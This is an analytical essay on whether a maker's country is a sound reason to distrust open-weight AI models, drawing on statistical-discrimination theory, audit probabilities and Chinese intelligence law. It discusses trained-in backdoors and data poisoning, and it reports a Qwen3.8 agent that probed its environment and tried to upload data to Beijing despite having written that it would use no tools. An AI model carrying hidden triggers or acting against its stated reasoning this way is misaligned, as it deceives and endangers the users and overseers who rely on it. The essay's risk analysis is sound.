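# Whether a developer's country of origin is a sound basis for distrusting its open-weight models

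## What the question is and how the argument from origin runs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of the strongest come from companies in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and governments and firms disagree over whether origin alone is a reason to avoid them. The question here is what a buyer can reasonably infer about a particular model from its maker's country before anyone has examined the model, not the wider question of whether China's AI programme is a threat. In policy, "origin" usually means publisher domicile, the country where the organisation that released the model is headquartered.

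In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) writes that in China's system "any company can function as an instrument of state power." Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that a model's origin reveals little about how to govern it. A piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) likewise warns policymakers against sorting models into good and bad by country.

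### Weights, and where they run

A large language model is an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that, during training, software adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text and can write its own. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the file can see every weight, but they can't read the weights as they would an ordinary program, and the only practical way to list what the model will do is to run it and watch.

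*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) compares what four Chinese developers publish. Alibaba (with Qwen3), DeepSeek (R1), Moonshot (Kimi K2) and Z.ai (GLM-4.5) all released weights, architecture and code. Each put out a technical report within three weeks of launch, and their licences let others modify the models and use them commercially. Developers in China and elsewhere seldom release their training data or full training code, so specialists object when people call these models "open source".

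Using a hosted service differs from running the same model oneself, because the model runs on someone else's servers and whatever the user types goes there. For DeepSeek's own chatbot, those servers are in China, as its privacy policy states. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* describes the flow as immediate and direct, with no European company in between. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words, so a startup that builds a coding assistant on the service sends out pieces of its codebase with every call. The operator also controls the output, and Remler points out that a user has no technical means of checking that the model answering is the one advertised, or that nobody altered its output on the server. Much of this is true of hosting in general.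 Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, notes that data sent to any closed model end up with the company that serves it.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues for tighter rules, grants that when users run the weights on their own machines, no data flow to China and nobody in Beijing can manipulate the connection. Users can also copy the file and keep it forever, which leads Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, to call it "genuinely unlike a Huawei switch." If an American cloud company hosts Chinese weights, the data go to that company instead. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have built in models from Zhipu, so a programmer may rely on a Chinese model without dealing with a Chinese firm.

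Running a model locally does not change what training put into its weights. If the developer trained a bad behavior into them, anyone who downloads the model gets that behavior too.

### What "distrust" can refer to

People who say they distrust Chinese models may be worried about a planted backdoor, answers that follow a government's line, or carelessness about safety.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, appears. For example, a coding model might write secure programs until a prompt names a certain ministry, and then leave a security flaw in the login check. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and the UK government's AI institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters. Because the behaviour appears only on the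 trigger, a compromised model can pass the leading safety benchmarks. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that no solid evidence has ever established this.

State-aligned framing means answers that adopt a government's preferred account of a subject. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values", and Remler describes Chinese models that deny or distort the Tiananmen Square massacre and present Beijing's territorial claims as settled fact. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found the slant in copies it ran locally, so it is in the weights and not only in a filter on the app. But framing can also arise unintentionally. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that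 GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The likely cause is the Chinese-language text they were trained on.

Carelessness takes two main forms. A model may help with requests it ought to refuse, which endangers third parties, or it may obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, which endangers the user. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 assisted with developing exploits but appeared potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI also noted that users who host open-weight models themselves can get round the models' safeguards. Weak refusals can also be useful. An experimental OpenAI model broke into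 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. According to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the platform investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

Some findings are hard to classify as backdoors. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced code 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt said the work was for a US defence contractor. That looks like a trigger, but it could equally be an association the model picked up from its training text. A backdoor is defined by intent, which output alone does not reveal.

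The argument from origin depends on the possibility of a backdoor, because testing can reveal slanted answers and weak security. A tester can ask about Tiananmen in two languages or run a standard set of hijacking attempts. Once the results are known, the developer's nationality adds little, since an American model and a Chinese one with the same score deserve the same caution. Only a fault designed to escape testing forces a buyer to rely on a proxy, an observable trait that stands in for something nobody can observe directly. Remler would object to limiting the argument to backdoors. He counts slanted answers and weak security among the risks that result from party rule and remain when a model is hosted locally. He may well be right that they are reasons to avoid many Chinese models, but those reasons come from test results.

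Dependence on a supplier is another, separate worry. Sharma thinks the real leverage lies in being the source of the next release, which adopters do not yet have. That could be true even if every Chinese model were clean.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Meta popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and many Chinese laboratories began by building on it. The dispute over origin became urgent after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, released its reasoning model R1 under a very permissive licence. Soon afterwards, the chipmaker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

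The first official reactions concerned DeepSeek's app. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) reports that Italian regulators blocked it from the Apple and Google stores, French and Irish officials began asking about privacy, and the chief administrative officer of the US House of Representatives warned members and staff not to use it. These were objections to a hosted service and gave no reason against running R1 on one's own machine.

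Meanwhile, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the platform, and 63% of the new modified models published there that month were based on Chinese models. Restrictions also began to cover the weights. In December 2025 the annual US defence bill required DeepSeek's models to be removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* notes that Chinese developers kept releasing models regardless. In a July 2026 speech, however, Xi Jinping praised open source but also called for "security and controllability."

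Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Sharma writes that independent measures place it within one generation of the leading American models. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days. K3's licence is more restrictive than R1's. A business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The release set off a dispute in Washington over whether to ban or sanction Chinese models. According to a Mozilla report that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight by August.

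### The argument in six premises

Distrust by jurisdiction has a precedent. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the antivirus software of the Russian company Kaspersky. Its reasoning, as Just Security summarises it, was that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with the intelligence services, and that the software's privileged access to users' systems was therefore an unacceptable risk however well the product worked. An antivirus program stays in contact with its vendor, though, and a downloaded file of weights does not. To carry the same reasoning over to open weights takes more steps than its advocates usually write out:

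1. The Chinese state can order a developer to plant hidden behaviour in a model.
2. The state would find this worth doing.
3. Commercial interest would not prevent it.
4. Developers elsewhere are materially less exposed.
5. "Chinese" picks out an identifiable group whose members are alike enough to treat together.
6. No better test is available.

Conclusion: origin is a sound basis for distrust.

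Premise 1 concerns compelled assistance, the help that a government can legally force a company to give, often in secret. Fedasiuk and Remler both base it on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate" with state intelligence work. Remler adds that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse, and that a company cannot appeal a demand for data to an independent court. The premise has to cover very different kinds of help, including handing over records and secretly altering a product before publication.

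The argument needs premise 2 because a state with the power to compel a developer may have no motive to use it. The state would have to want sabotage that reaches everyone at once, including Chinese users and foreign security researchers, and that it cannot recall. Premise 3 concerns the developer, which could lose customers and its reputation if anyone found the backdoor. This premise holds if the state's order overrides the developer's interest in keeping them, or if the developer expects never to be caught.

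The argument needs premise 4 because buyers mostly choose between one model and another. If an American or French company could be secretly compelled just as easily, premises 1 to 3 would justify distrusting every developer, and a model's origin would not help buyers choose. Remler draws the necessary contrast between China's developers and technology "built under the rule of law."

Premise 5 requires that the developers resemble one another in state entanglement, the degree to which a government owns, funds, directs or uses them. It also requires that we can tell which models are Chinese. This can be hard to tell because a model has a lineage, a chain of earlier models from which its weights derive. Developers fine-tune existing models (train them further to change or specialise their behaviour), merge them (combine the weights of two or more), and distil them (train one model on the outputs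 of another, usually stronger one). DeepSeek itself used distillation to make smaller versions of R1, building some on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and others on Meta's Llama 3, so the Llama versions have a Chinese publisher but an American base model.

Premise 6 makes origin the deciding evidence rather than one piece of evidence among others. The main alternative is an audit, whose value depends on its detection rate, the probability that it finds a backdoor if there is one. Critics of Chinese models disagree about what an audit can establish. Fedasiuk holds that no certificate could ever rule out a backdoor, even in a mid-sized model. The Just Security article lists the presence of backdoors among the things testers can measure, and calls for standards based on such measurements.

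How the argument fails depends on which premise is false. If any of the first three is false, there is little hidden danger to infer. If premise 4 is false, models from other countries carry the danger too, and if premise 5 is false, only some Chinese developers or models carry it. If only premise 6 is false, the danger is real and unevenly spread, but there is a better test than origin and a buyer should use it.

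Even if the argument from origin is sound, it does not settle what to do. Fedasiuk takes the legal exposure of Chinese developers seriously but still thinks an outright ban would be unenforceable and would harm American developers. Distrust also comes in degrees. A ministry might keep a model out of a weapons system for reasons that should not concern a restaurant using the same model to translate its menu.

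## When a maker's country is a reasonable guide to a hidden risk

Economists call this kind of reasoning statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by a proxy, such as the group they belong to. Most of the literature concerns employers and job applicants, and it explains unequal treatment without assuming hostility. Fang and Moro's *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (2010) describes these employers as ordinary profit maximisers who, in most versions of the theory, lack information. A buyer who avoids Chinese models may likewise have no hostility toward China.

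### How much weight a group average deserves

Edmund Phelps set out the basic theory in 1972. An employer knows an applicant's group and sees a test score, which equals the applicant's true skill plus random error. If skill and error both follow bell curves, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

estimated skill = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = σ² / (σ² + σₑ²)

Here σ² measures how much members of the group differ from one another in skill, and σₑ² measures the error in the test. When the test is precise, w is close to 1 and the group hardly affects the estimate, but as the test gets noisier, w falls toward 0 and everyone in the group gets nearly the same estimate whatever they scored.

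For an AI model, the "skill" is freedom from hidden faults and the "score" is the result of an audit. The less reliable the audit, the more a sensible buyer relies on what is known about similar makers. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives reasons to think audits are unreliable. Sequoia alleges no backdoor in Qwen or Kimi, but argues that having the weights "cannot prove the absence of one", because the weights don't reveal which training data somebody poisoned, and because implanted behaviour has survived further training in experiments. The programmer Simon Willison attributes the same difficulty to unpublished training data. But American developers of open-weight models seldom publish their data either. Weak audits are a reason to rely more on prior beliefs about every maker, but they aren't a reason to distrust one maker more than another.

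Variety within the group also increases w. Meinhardt and colleagues describe China's open-weight developers as a diverse set, so a test of a particular model should count for more than it would if those developers were all alike.

In Phelps's theory, a group can face a penalty even when it is as good as another on average. If the test is noisier for one group, its high scorers get less credit than equally high scorers in the other. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain added in 1977 that a risk-averse employer will pay the group with the noisier test less on average. A cautious ministry could reason the same way about a company it finds hard to assess. But opacity doesn't match nationality closely. Outsiders can examine the weights of Kimi K3 but not those of a closed American model.

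Kenneth Arrow's 1973 account of discrimination starts with identical groups. Employers can see an applicant's group for free but must pay to learn the applicant's skill, and they already have a belief about how skill is distributed in each group. If they expect few skilled people in one group, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the expectation comes true. Something similar could happen with AI models. If buyers reject Chinese models whatever an audit finds, Chinese developers gain nothing in those markets by paying for audits or opening their training records, so they would look as opaque as buyers had supposed. Arrow's mechanism can't explain all of the suspicion, however, since China's National Intelligence Law applies to a developer whatever its customers believe.

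### Which group, and what the country stands for

A buyer could class Kimi K3 as a model from a Chinese company, a model from a start-up, an open-weight model, or a model with more than a trillion parameters. Each class could have a different rate of backdoors, and the buyer can't work out which rate to use by arithmetic alone. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but no class of models has reliable statistics on state-planted backdoors. The buyer therefore has to choose a class by considering what would cause such a backdoor.

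A falling barometer predicts a storm, but someone who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more from the barometer. Reichenbach called this relation screening off: the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm. In the case of AI models, the likely causes are who owns and directs the developer, which governments can compel it, and who can change the model after the buyer installs it. If those are the only routes by which country matters, then

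P(backdoor | ownership, legal exposure, control of updates, country) = P(backdoor | ownership, legal exposure, control of updates)

and a buyer who knows the three facts can ignore the flag. Consider two invented companies. One was founded in Hangzhou, but its owners, staff and servers are now all in Toronto. The other has its registered headquarters in Delaware and trains its models in Shenzhen, with a team that answers to a Chinese parent company. Publisher domicile gets the second company badly wrong.

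Examining the specific causes of risk adds less to knowing the country when a company operates entirely in China. Its legal exposure follows from its location, so a buyer who already knows where it operates learns little from finding out that the National Intelligence Law binds it. The list of causes may also be incomplete. Officials can put pressure on a company through licences, or on its engineers through their families, and no share register or statute records that pressure. The company's country would still be some evidence of it. Control of updates is much easier to separate from country, because a downloaded Chinese model and a hosted one carry quite different exposure.

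An essay in Lawfare calls for "component-by-component scrutiny" of Chinese models, which is roughly how screening off would be applied in practice. That scrutiny costs money, while looking up a developer's country is free. A small firm choosing a model for its customer emails won't investigate who owns each developer, and it would be odd to call that irrational.

### What a clean audit changes

Let p be the probability, before any audit, that a model contains a backdoor, and let d be the audit's detection rate. Suppose that auditors never raise a false alarm. A model then passes in one of two ways: it is clean, with probability 1 − p, or it has a backdoor that the auditors miss, with probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd, so the probability of a backdoor after a clean audit is

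p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a buyer worries about the government of maker A's country. The buyer sets the prior for a hidden risk at 2% for maker A and 0.2% for maker B.

| Probability of a backdoor (invented figures) | No audit | Clean weak audit (d = 0.3) | Clean strong audit (d = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 2% | 1.41% | 0.10% |
| Maker B | 0.2% | 0.14% | 0.01% |

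Of 10,000 models from makers like A, 200 would have backdoors. The weak audit would catch 60 of them, leaving 140 among the 9,940 models that pass. The strong audit would catch 190, leaving 10 among the 9,810 that pass.

A stays about ten times as risky as B in every column because a clean audit multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 1 − d for both makers, leaving the ratio of the odds unchanged. A good audit may still make origin irrelevant to the decision, since a strongly audited A, at 0.10%, is safer than an unaudited B, at 0.2%. With these priors, an audited A becomes safer than an unaudited B once the detection rate exceeds about 90%.

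The example assumes that the audit works equally well on both makers, which could easily be false. A state with a skilled intelligence service might hide a backdoor better than a criminal who tampers with B's training data. If the strong audit caught only half of A's backdoors, A's risk after a clean result would be about 1%, five times that of an unaudited B. The case for replacing nationality with testing therefore depends heavily on how good real audits are.

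### The same risk at different stakes

Whether 0.10% is low enough depends on what the model is for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that using the model saves the buyer $1 million compared with doing without it, and that a backdoor would cost $200 million. The buyer breaks even if the probability of a backdoor is 0.5%. A is not worth using after a weak audit, when its expected loss is about $2.8 million. It is worth using after a strong audit, when its expected loss is about $200,000, and so is B without an audit, at $400,000.

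If a backdoor would instead cost $20 billion, as it might in a power grid, the break-even probability falls to 0.005%. Every entry in the table then fails, including strongly audited B, whose expected loss is $2 million. Choosing the maker from the friendlier country wouldn't make the risk acceptable. The model would need a better audit, or the buyer would have to limit what a backdoor could do, for instance by cutting the model off from the network and the controls.

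With strong audits of both makers, A is acceptable if a backdoor would cost less than about $1 billion, and B if it would cost less than about $10 billion. Origin decides the choice only between those figures. Below that range a buyer can use either, and above it neither. Without audits, the range is $50 million to $500 million. The upper limit is ten times the lower one because the priors differ tenfold. Better auditing moves the range towards higher stakes, where there are fewer buyers.

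### Nobody has measured the prior

The 2% and the 0.2% are made up, and no one can replace them with measured rates, because nobody has publicly confirmed a state-planted backdoor in a released model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated Chinese models jointly with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and none of the five findings in their report is a planted backdoor. The closest is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The report also has a classified annex, so the absence of a confirmed case applies only to the public record.

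The closest thing to a confirmed case came in October 2026. The Canadian company Cohere, which sells competing models, was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a set of security tasks designed by Microsoft, and had asked it for a rule to flag malicious downloads. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, blocked the connection. In *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, Cohere presents this as evidence against the idea that data can't leave a company that runs the weights on its own servers.

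A backdoor is only one possible explanation for this behavior. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces, and if Alibaba's simulations routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, reports that some researchers think a messy training environment is a more likely cause than espionage. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's own models had picked up strange habits in training, and Cohere says it can't tell which explanation is right.

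A backdoor built to send data home would presumably name the same server each time. In an experiment described in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point cut off the model's upload command just before the destination and let the model finish it 64 times. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. That counts against a fixed destination, but it doesn't show how often the model decides to upload, because every replay began after that decision. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", and recommends denying the model broad autonomy anyway. That seems right regardless of who made the model.

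The incident also shows why a clean record is hard to interpret. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, so an auditor who ran the model a thousand times would have had at most about a 1% chance of seeing it. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that a forensic analysis of DeepSeek-R1 by the security company HiddenLayer found no country-specific backdoors. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the analysis was to detect a backdoor if one existed, which nobody knows. Suppose auditors who detect 30% of backdoors had examined 300 independent models from makers like A. Even if one model in fifty contained a backdoor, the auditors would find none about one time in six.

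A buyer without a measured prior can work backwards from the break-even probability. The buyer with $200 million at risk needs only to judge whether the probability is above or below 0.5%. A restaurant that uses a model to translate menus can be wrong about the prior by a factor of a hundred and still make the right choice. But for buyers near the threshold, the decision depends on the prior, which each side of the dispute can set to suit itself. A careful buyer would try several priors and admit it if the decision changes.

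### An adversary who reads the rules

The formula treats p as fixed, but an intelligence service can change it. If American buyers screen only Chinese models, a service that wants hidden behaviour in American software has good reason to avoid working through Chinese developers. It could place poisoned documents on the web for American companies to collect, or publish an altered copy of a Western model under a harmless name. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run malicious code, and that danger doesn't depend on where the original maker is based.

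In the invented example, suppose screening A pushes the adversary towards B and raises B's prior from 0.2% to 0.6%. Unaudited B, supposedly the safe choice, then has an expected loss of $1.2 million in the $200 million case, and it fails.

Defenders of screening can reply that the other routes are harder. A developer under orders controls the whole training run and can check before release that the trigger works. An outsider who scatters documents across the web can't know which of them a laboratory will keep. If the other routes are much less likely to work, screening reduces the total danger even though some of it moves elsewhere. This is a fair reply, though the experiment in which 250 documents sufficed makes the web route look easier than one might have hoped. The reply also supports a narrower rule than defenders of screening usually want. They can audit makers like A more often, but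 they have to audit some models from everywhere, because otherwise an adversary can be certain that some route is unchecked.

### Innocent firms

Even with a prior of 2%, 98 in 100 models from makers like A are clean, and a rule based on origin punishes their developers for something a government might do. The economist William Spriggs objected to the concept of statistical discrimination. Quartz reports that he saw it as an example of how racism gets into economic theory, because it lets bigoted beliefs pass as conclusions from observed differences between groups.

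Judging a company by its country is different from judging a person that way. A job applicant has a claim to individual consideration that a software supplier does not have, and no buyer owes Moonshot a sale. But this difference doesn't justify extending suspicion based on a company's legal position to Chinese-born engineers working in California, whose ancestry has no bearing on which government can compel their employer. Spriggs's worry about prejudice passing for inference also applies with some force when the prior is unmeasured. One way to check for prejudice is to ask whether the buyer would treat a maker in another country with equal legal exposure the same way.

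Fairness also matters for incentives. In a 1983 extension of Phelps's theory, described by Fang and Moro, Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed that people invest less in their skills when employers measure those skills poorly, because the investment earns them less. A developer that can never clear its name has even less to gain from trying. A rule that starts with a harsher prior for Chinese developers but lets a strong audit overcome it gives honest firms a reason to be open, which an absolute ban on their models would not.

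### Thorbecke's argument and the case for suspicion

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, argues that "national origin is a poor proxy for reliability." She thinks it matters more whether outsiders can examine the model. A company can inspect an open-weight model, modify it and run it on machines that never send data out, whereas with a closed American model it has to trust the maker. She cites the Swedish Defence Research Agency, which examined DeepSeek and found stock answers on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party but no technical backdoors. The agency concluded that public bodies could use the models after a local security analysis and some adaptation, but it did not recommend DeepSeek's own website or app for government work.

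Her main example is Cognition, a San Francisco company that built its coding model SWE-1.7 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and sells coding tools to banks and government agencies. The security company CrowdStrike had found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects such as Tibet or Falun Gong. Cognition tested its own model and newer ones for the same effect and found no statistically meaningful difference. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) did find such a gap in Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, though Luria's company sells a remedy. If both results hold, Chinese models and their derivatives differ a good deal from one another, which favours testing each model over judging the group.

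This is persuasive evidence about reliability but weaker evidence about backdoors. Cognition was testing its own product, and it used trigger words that other people had already identified, whereas whoever plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that testers won't guess. Thorbecke writes that nobody needs to trust a company "if you can independently verify it", but hidden triggers make that verification difficult.

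The House committees argue for acting on origin by pointing to experience with telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models could be harder to remove because users can rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. If mistakes are that hard to reverse, waiting for proof is a poor policy. The committees could have made more of a second reason, which is that one government could give the same order to several developers. A country that spreads its systems across Qwen, Kimi and GLM is therefore less diversified than it appears, even if it knows who owns each company.

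Which side has the stronger argument depends partly on the stakes. Thorbecke does for a business that can isolate the model and survive the worst it might do, as most buyers can. Where a hidden fault would be ruinous and hard to undo, the committees' caution is better justified, but an unexamined American model isn't good enough there either. Between these cases, origin can be a legitimate deciding factor, and how often it should be depends on how much higher the prior is for a Chinese maker than for its competitors. The example assumed a tenfold gap. If other governments can compel their own developers almost as easily, the ratio falls towards one and the range of stakes in which origin matters shrinks towards nothing.

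## What Chinese law can require of an AI developer

Premise 1 is that the Chinese state can order a developer to plant hidden behaviour in a model. People who assert this usually have in mind Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. *Huawei chairman accuses American critics of hypocrisy over NSA hacks* (Byford, 2019) reports that the American diplomat Robert Strayer was telling allies that Chinese law "requires firms to support and assist Beijing's vast security apparatus." That is close to the wording of Article 7. It is less clear whether "support" includes tampering with a product, partly because another Chinese law forbids companies to put malicious programs in their products.

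### What the statutes require

China's legislature passed the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) in June 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep any secrets they learn about that work. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to require organisations and citizens to provide "necessary support, assistance and cooperation". Both articles apply to private AI companies because they are organisations.

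Other articles limit the agencies, at least on paper. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of organisations. Article 27 lets anyone bring a complaint against officers who exceed their powers and bans retaliation. Under Article 28, a person who violates the law and obstructs intelligence work can face dismissal, a warning or up to fifteen days in detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking secrets, so an engineer who told a foreign customer about an order would risk at least as much as one who refused to comply.

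None of these articles mentions altering a product. Articles 16 and 17 give officers specific powers to enter premises, question people, read files, and requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. To require a developer to alter a model, an official would have to treat the alteration as necessary support for intelligence work, a term the law never defines. Article 2 describes that work mostly as supplying information for national decisions and for preventing threats. A backdoor that made a model leak a foreign ministry's documents would fit this description fairly well, but one that damaged a power grid would fit it badly. A determined official could probably still justify the second kind by citing Article 2's mention of "other important national interests".

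The Cybersecurity Law comes closer to requiring engineering help. Under Article 30 of the version in force since January 2026, network operators must give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security agencies when those agencies lawfully protect national security or investigate crimes (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026). A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, and the law covers networks in mainland China. Moonshot qualifies because it runs a chatbot there. A laboratory that only uploaded weights to a foreign website could argue that it was not a network operator, but few leading developers are in that position.

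The same law also contains the best textual argument against premise 1. Article 24 forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs, and Article 50 extends the ban to application software. Neither article makes an exception for programs requested by an intelligence agency. A provider that causes harm or refuses to fix the problem faces a fine of at least 50,000 yuan (about $7,400), or up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are exceptionally severe.

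This may not protect a foreign user much. The law does not define a malicious program, and a file of weights may not be a program. The law's territorial limit is a bigger problem, because a model that misbehaves only when a prompt names a foreign ministry might harm no network in mainland China. The duty in Article 30, by contrast, applies to the operator in China even if the threat that worries the agencies is abroad.

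The other relevant rules are narrower. The wording of the first comes from China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must do | Could it cover altering a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterespionage Law, Article 41 | Telecoms, internet, postal and delivery companies | Assist state security when it investigates espionage | Hardly, since it applies only to investigations |
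| Data Security Law (2021) | Organisations and individuals whose data the police or state security need | Cooperate when the agencies collect those data | No |
| Rules on security vulnerabilities in network products (2021) | Makers of network products | Report flaws to the industry ministry within two days | No, since the flaw must already exist |

The Data Security Law matters most for hosted services, because a developer does not receive prompts from users who run the weights themselves. Officials could still ask for its training data. The law also bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without the government's approval. If foreign police wanted DeepSeek's training records to trace a suspected backdoor, DeepSeek would need that approval before handing them over.

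The vulnerability rules may be useful to an intelligence service. They bar people who find a flaw from passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the ministry learns of an accidental weakness in a popular model and shares it with the intelligence services, they could exploit it without asking anyone to plant anything. Copies already downloaded would stay vulnerable until their users replaced them. But the drafters had ordinary network products in mind, and it's unclear whether a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a web page counts as a reportable flaw.

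### An open-ended duty or a general slogan

The broad reading of Article 7 dates from a few weeks after the law passed. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, argues that the law obliges companies to help China's own services gather intelligence, whereas the Counterespionage Law of 2014 required them to prevent and stop spying against China. He describes this as a shift from "defense" to "offense". The new law adopts Xi Jinping's "comprehensive" concept of national security, which covers economic and cultural matters as well as military ones, so almost any subject could count as a security matter. Tanner finds no stated right to refuse. The law punishes obstruction but does not specify whether simply declining to help is obstruction, and it has no procedure for suspending an improper demand while someone challenges it.

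Gu Bin, a law professor in Beijing, replied to the law's critics that Article 7 doesn't authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work "must be defensive in nature". The Diplomat (2019) objected that Gu concedes the duty to help and disputes only when it begins.

Jeremy Daum, a Yale scholar, argued for a narrow reading of Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law in 2024 on China Law Translate, the website he founded. He thinks it is far from clear that the drafters meant to make people actively help gather information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, since the law's penalties apply only to obstruction. The phrase "in accordance with the law" may also bring in the limits of other statutes, such as the one protecting personal information. The law doesn't define "intelligence", but Daum takes Article 11 as the best guide to its focus. That article tells the agencies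 to collect information about conduct endangering China that foreign groups carry out, direct or take part in.

Daum grants that Chinese companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the police or state security, and that nothing in his reading of the law stops the government from spying. When China broadened its counterespionage law in 2023, he told AFP that the vague definitions gave the authorities more latitude (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023, *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect*).

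Daum seems to be right about Article 7 taken alone. It resembles the many Chinese provisions that make everyone responsible for national security, and it is too general to be the basis for a sabotage programme. Article 14 is harder to reconcile with his view, because a power to "require" assistance makes little sense if the recipient may decline. His use of Article 11 should only partly reassure a foreign user. A backdoor aimed at American dentists would be hard to justify as a response to a foreign threat, but one aimed at a defence ministry that Beijing accuses of containing China would be much easier to justify. Article 10 also authorises the agencies to work abroad by whatever "methods, means and channels" they need.

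The drafting history doesn't settle the matter either. The draft of May 2017 listed enterprises and social groups among those who had to assist, but the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner sees the change as a softening that the drafters had to accept. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, concludes instead that the legislators dropped the list so that the duty would cover every kind of organisation. On either reading, the law still covers AI companies.

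### Who would uphold a refusal

Huawei paid for a detailed defence of the narrow reading, a 37-page opinion by the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which it sent to American regulators in May 2018. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers officials to demand a backdoor, and that intelligence officers cannot make companies act against their legitimate interests. *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) reports other lawyers' responses to these claims. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called the first argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the wider duty to cooperate. A partner at a Chinese firm, asked what would happen if Huawei refused, said that no such case existed and that China "does not have such a litigation path".

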